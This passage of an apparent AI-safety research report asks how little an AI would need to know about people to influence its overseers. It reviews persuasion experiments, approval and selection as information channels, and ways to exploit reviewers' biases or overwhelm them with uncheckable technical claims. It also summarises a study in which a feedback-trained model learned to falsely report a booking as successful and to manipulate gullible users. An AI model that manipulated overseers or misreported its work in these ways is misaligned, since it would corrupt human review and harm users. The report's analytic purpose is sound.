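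The student accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the correct answers. It had therefore learned part of an arbitrary function from text about other things. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the words learned to answer in the right format but learned nothing useful about the network.

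Text alone transferred a skill from a teacher model to one student model that already had it in a weaker form. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

These results show that technical-looking data can carry information about their author that people can't detect by reading them. They are much weaker evidence that a model could infer human psychology from human code. A programmer's brain doesn't share starting weights with a language model, and source files don't record the probability of each token the programmer might have typed. Code written by AI is more likely to transmit such information, but the effect would probably be strongest in a student built from the same model that wrote the code, and that student would already have been trained on the same human text.

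### Models that researchers kept ignorant

Other researchers have removed a subject from the training data and checked whether the model learns it anyway. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

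The researchers tested the models by comparing the probabilities each gave to the possible answers to 1,076 questions. They had to choose their tests carefully, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option version. The filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge showed no decline. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. When the researchers instead suppressed knowledge after training, further training on even ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the suppression. This suggests that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

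The remaining text still included much general biology, so it probably contained indirect evidence about some of the missing facts, but the models did not put that evidence together. The models were small, however, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the original questions correctly. The test also measured what the models knew rather than what they could work out with time to reason. A larger model might recover more of the missing facts from the same text.

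O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering offers limited protection. When they gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. Keeping a fact out of the training data therefore doesn't prevent a model from using it once somebody mentions it.

#### Reading only old books

A second group of models was trained only on text written before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913.

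Both groups measured the surprisal of short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text, from the probabilities the models assigned to them. Surprisal rose for events after each model's cutoff date, whereas a modern model's surprisal in the test by Luo and colleagues changed little across the centuries. The models evidently could not predict much of the later 20th century from what came before. This is to be expected, since many of its events depended on accidents that no earlier document recorded.

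The measure is an imprecise test of what a model knows. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that the model's surprise began to rise gradually before the cutoff, because the court chronicles in its training data ended in 1820. Surprise also rose for other models trained on older text, including one whose training data contained the test text.

Even careful filtering let later information through. The model trained by Levine and colleagues could name the US president in 1936 and had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues mention a model of 19th-century London that printed "Digitized by Google". In such cases, a correct answer about the future may come from later text left in the training data, such as a footnote, instead of from inference.

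Some researchers hope to test whether language models can make scientific discoveries. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that finding patterns in data would not be enough, because too few relevant observations existed, and that language models lack a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses.

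But Einstein had few observations too, so a model's failure would not show that the evidence was insufficient. Current models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are also weak at much easier tasks. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 43.3% and a model trained on pre-1900 text scored 36.7%, while a small modern model scored 77.4%. If such a model succeeded, it would show how much physics someone can infer from human writing, whereas this report is about inferring facts about humanity from technical data.

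Levine and colleagues tested something close to the reverse of inferring facts about people from technical data. They gave models with extensive knowledge of people, but none of digital computers, several example Python programs and asked for new ones. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model with knowledge of code that had to learn about people would face a different problem, because it could not use an explanation in English.

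### What a clean test would need

Nearly all of these models were trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they had already learned the candidate answers, including the map with Paris on it, the villains and the 19th century. A more direct test would train a model only on code, mathematics or simulated data and then look for knowledge of people, but no published example has been found. The closest work is on models that write code. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) found that these models reproduce social prejudices in their programs, and that larger ones do so more. The worst affected was OpenAI's Codex, but it descends from GPT-3, so its prejudices could easily have come from the ordinary text GPT-3 was trained on.

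A clean test would train a model from random weights on only the chosen technical data. Developers would also have to build the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, from those data, because an ordinary tokenizer lists common English words and word fragments. Luo and colleagues built their own tokenizer for a similar reason. The developers would have to exclude AI-written code and skip the usual training in conversation, since both would bring in human knowledge from outside the data.

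Questioning the model would be difficult, because it would have learned human language only from names and comments. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities it gives to two short files. The first file, y, would reflect a true fact about people, and the second, y′, would differ only in that fact. For example, y could list the pack sizes in a shop whose customers count in tens, and y′ those in a shop whose customers count in eights. To test word order, the files could contain sentences made of arbitrary symbols.

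The model might favour the true version for some unrelated reason, such as a general preference for shorter patterns. A second model of the same size, trained on simulated physics that carries no information about people, would provide a control. If A is the model trained on technical data and B is the control, the score for each fact would be

log₂ (P_A(y) / P_A(y′)) − log₂ (P_B(y) / P_B(y′))

This is the number of bits by which training on technical data, compared with training on the simulated data, shifts the odds towards the truth. It could be positive by luck for a single fact, so the test would need many facts. Suppose the test used 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, with yes and no correct equally often, and the model favoured the correct answer for 600 of them. Guessing would do that well less than once in a billion tries. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to about 0.029 bits per fact,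 or 29 bits in total.

Such a test would still give the model both candidates. To test whether it needs them, researchers could train both models further on a large body of human records and add up each one's prediction loss in bits during this training. If model A's total were lower, its technical training would have given it a head start. Some of that head start might have nothing to do with people, because practice with nested brackets in code could make nested clauses easier to predict. Repeating the comparison with records of an invented society, written in an equally complex language, would help separate this general skill from what the model had inferred about people.

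The experiment would also need a test of its sensitivity. Researchers could invent a population of programmers with perhaps 20 yes-or-no habits, generate code that faintly reflects those habits, and check how many a model recovers. If the model missed habits that the code clearly revealed, its failure to learn about real people would mean little. Training models of several sizes would show whether larger ones recover more.

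A positive result would set a minimum on how much the technical data reveal, but a negative result would not limit how much they could reveal. Training the models is practical at a modest scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained several from scratch on different versions of the same data, and Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of their model with the same design but different training text.

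## How little must be known about human psychology to influence an overseer?

A model could do badly on such a test and still have enough information to affect one decision. Landauer's estimate for a person's whole memory is about a billion bits, but one bit is enough to record whether an overseer accepts or rejects a design. To predict that decision, a system needs only the facts about the overseer that bear on it. Influencing the decision may take even less information, because the system only has to identify which of two versions is more likely to be approved.

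Suppose a group of reviewers approves 60% of the designs drawn in blue ink and 40% of equally good designs drawn in black. A system with one bit of information about the reviewers, namely which colour does better, could raise its approval rate from 50% to 60% by always using that colour instead of choosing at random. It would not need to know why the reviewers prefer blue, or even that they perceive the designs by sight.

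Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how much knowledge it takes to influence real people. Many compare messages tailored to an individual with generic ones, so they measure how much facts about that person add to a message's effect.

### Does it help to know the person?

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports three field experiments in which online advertisements reached over 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched people's level of extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. According to David Stillwell, one of the researchers, a single Facebook "Like" was enough data to target someone. But earlier research had already linked Likes to personality, so the researchers only needed the Like to pick out a type from an existing list.

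These percentages are relative. If one person in 1,000 would have bought a product anyway, a 50% increase raises that to 1.5 in 1,000. Some comparisons were also with mismatched advertisements, which may have put people off.

Language models made it easy to write a different message for each person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit a psychological profile influenced people more than generic messages did.

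*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage in tailoring messages to the reader among 8,587 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some were generic, some used one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, and some used false facts about the reader. Compared with a group that read nothing, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points on average, the tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between generic and tailored messages could easily be due to chance, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

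Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have poorly understood what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to a stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that their result does not show that personalization can't work, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

Conversation might give a model more opportunity to use its knowledge. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them.

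That figure compares an AI with humans, so it doesn't measure the gain from personalization. With the facts, GPT-4's odds were 49% higher than without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error and says the difference is not significant. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

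*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments with language models. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, for an average of nine minutes. The simplest form of personalization gave the model the person's initial opinion and their own explanation of it. More elaborate forms also used nine demographic and political facts, and trained models on data from earlier conversations. Without personalization, the conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added an estimated 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

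Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant saw six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Language models wrote some of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones in the first study. In the second, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals.

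| Study | People | What they received | What the writer or model knew about them | Gain over generic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One 200-word message | One to nine facts | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | A short debate | Six facts | 49% higher odds of agreement, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | A nine-minute conversation | Their opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | 0.43 points |
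| Caffier and colleagues, first study | 658 | Donation appeals of up to 280 characters | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | 642 | The same | The same | 2.6% of the bonus |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The debates by Salvi and colleagues involved too few people to distinguish a large gain from a tiny one, so they are compatible with the small gain in the *Science* paper. The advertising and ChatGPT studies matched messages to psychological traits, whereas most of the later studies used demographic facts, which may be a poor guide to what convinces someone. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI-written appeals in both of their studies but changed the human writers. In the second study, people wrote the tailored appeals for readers like themselves, which might explain the better result, though the data don't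 show that the gain was limited to human writing.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) both cite studies in which personalization added little to a good generic message. There was little evidence until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

The experiments used very few bits of personal information. Caffier and colleagues sorted people into 24 groups, and identifying a person's group takes at most 4.6 bits. But the models that wrote the generic messages had already learned what people in general find convincing from an enormous amount of human writing. The experiments therefore suggest that a system with this general knowledge doesn't need personal information about a particular overseer to influence them, but they provide little evidence about a system without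 that knowledge.

### Changing an action without changing a mind

An overseer's approval is an action, and people can act differently without changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade people to sign real petitions in conversations of about seven minutes. Compared with conversations about an unrelated subject, these raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

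The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't.

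The choice of psychological strategy also made fairly little difference. All eight raised signing by 16 to 24 points. In the first experiment, instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200 worked about as well as instructions to give people information. This suggests that a persuader can get most of the effect without knowing which approach suits people best. However, the experiments did not test personalization, and signing a petition requires very little of a person, while an overseer responsible for a bridge has much more reason to be careful.

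Clark's *Import AI 414* describes another experiment, a 2025 study in which 1,242 people in the United States took a quiz and had a reason to be careful because they earned a bonus for accuracy. Some of them discussed the questions by text with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. The model was better than the human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers. Its influence weakened as the quiz went on, perhaps because participants began to recognize its style. Overseers who review the same system every day might learn to resist it in the same way.

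### Images that mislead both networks and people

Some human tendencies may be accessible to a system that has never studied people. An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. People usually see the change as harmless noise, if they notice it at all. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes affect people too.

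In three of their experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants could compare two altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked. In one version, the picture showed neither of two things, such as a sheep and a chair. The researchers altered one copy to make networks more likely to classify it as a sheep and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a chair, then asked which copy looked more like a sheep. Participants chose the copy altered towards the object in the question about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The bias was present even when no colour value in any pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it grew with larger changes.

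Noise alone does not explain the result. In another experiment, the second copy had the same alteration as the first, but flipped left to right. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same, but the alteration no longer fits the picture. People still favoured the copy with the unflipped alteration. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are sensitive to the same complex statistical patterns in natural images.

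If that is right, some of what influences human sight comes from the way the world looks, and a system could learn it from pictures. But these networks already had some information about people, because they had learned from photographs that people took and sorted into human categories, such as "sheep" and "chair". For at least one experiment, the researchers also added a layer that imitates the blurring in a human retina. A system trained on microscope images and engineering drawings might learn different patterns.

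The agreement between people and networks may also depend on which images researchers choose. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined a more conspicuous type of misleading image. It tested whether agreement held both for people who saw the most recognizable example in each category and for people who saw the least recognizable. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, it argues that the agreement is weak and depends on the images and the design of the experiment. The bias they found in their own experiments appeared in every category they tested, but it was small, and judging which of two nearly identical pictures looks more like a sheep is very different from deciding whether to approve a transit network.

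### How much can approval teach?

A system that starts out knowing nothing about its overseers can learn about them from their verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a million verdicts carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is 8% of Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of the information an adult stores about English, and 0.1% of Landauer's estimate of the information in a person's memory.

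An overseer's verdict to approve or reject a design would usually reveal less than one bit about the overseer. If overseers approve 90% of designs, a verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, and much of that information is about the designs rather than the overseers. More accurate overseers reveal less about their own weaknesses. A system that already knew which designs were good would learn nothing new from an overseer who never made a mistake. From one who misjudged 5% of the designs, it would learn at most 0.29 bits per verdict, or about 36 kilobytes from a million verdicts.

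Even so, the system can learn a simple habit from few verdicts. In the ink example, suppose it starts with even odds on which colour does better. Each verdict adds an average of 0.117 bits of evidence for the right answer, so the system could expect to reach odds of 9 to 1 after about 27 verdicts. Written comments could teach it much more. At one bit per character, a 500-character comment contains up to 500 bits for a reader who knows the language.

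People also supply information by choosing among outputs. Picking the best of N outputs adds at most log₂ N bits, like any choice from a list. This also limits how far selection can favour misleading outputs. If each output independently has probability p of being misleading, the chance that at least one of N is misleading is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np

If one design in 1,000 looks good but is bad, an overseer choosing from 12 designs will pick such a design at most 1.2% of the time, even if they always prefer it to the others.

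Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this kind of selection in a study of political persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn it chose from 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in another, so its choice added at most 3.6 or 4.3 bits per reply. This increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 points for open-weight models. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

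The same calculation supports the view in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a human model inside a system favours misleading designs more strongly than repeated human rejection does. If a team tries 1,000 versions of a system and keeps the one whose designs it likes best, its choice adds at most 10 bits of selection. A system that accurately models the team's judgement could compare a billion designs internally before showing one. This would add up to 30 bits of selection for each design it shows, without any further human verdicts.

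### Training on user approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed what a model can learn from approval alone. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations. Language models played the users, and the ratings came from the same Llama model in three of the four settings and from GPT-4o-mini in the fourth.

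In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way.

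Most real users might not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also tested populations in which only some users did. When only 2% rewarded it, the model learned to recognize them from clues in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change in the model's behavior.

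The ratings contained little information compared with what the model already had. The four settings had about 128,000 different starting prompts, and one rating for each would carry at most 16 kilobytes, about a millionth of the model's size at 16 bits per parameter. The feedback therefore probably selected from behaviours that the model had already learned from human writing, as insecure code seems to have selected an existing character. The model didn't have to learn from the ratings what a lie was or how a gullible person talks.

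The users were also simulated, and the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions partly to make some users easy to exploit. Real people might notice a missing booking sooner. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.

### Small effects and a missing language

People less worried about persuasion can point out that most of these effects are modest. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training in the *Science* paper moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after a month. Participants were also paid to take part, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. This last objection is weaker for an overseer, who is paid to read what a system produces.

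Small effects can also add up over many decisions. Suppose a flawed design has a 1% chance of passing review, and a slight influence raises this to 2%. Over 100 flawed designs, the chance that at least one passes rises from 63% to 87%. If a second reviewer checked every design and made unrelated mistakes at the same 2% rate, that chance would fall to about 4%. But two people are likely to share some weaknesses, and a system that had learned a general human tendency could influence both.

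A more serious limitation is that every model in the persuasion studies had learned from a vast amount of human writing. A system trained only on technical data would have to discover by trial and error which outputs affect people, and training on approval can reinforce only the behaviours the system tries. It could easily discover an overseer's preference for blue ink, because about half of its early designs might use blue. But if only one output in a trillion were a persuasive false argument in English, the system would have to submit about a trillion outputs, on average, to produce one.

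An AI might not need to know much psychology to influence an overseer if it could communicate at all. In the *Science* paper, the most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 2.3 points more than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, about five times the gain from personalization. Choosing that strategy from a list of eight takes 3 bits, though identifying it as the best took thousands of conversations. The strategy also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

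A technical system would have plenty of facts about its own subject, and overseers expect a design to come with supporting figures. Information was the least effective strategy for getting people to sign petitions, so it might not win an overseer's approval either. If it does, an overseer could be most vulnerable to a long list of technical claims that nobody has time to check, and producing such a list takes little knowledge of human psychology.
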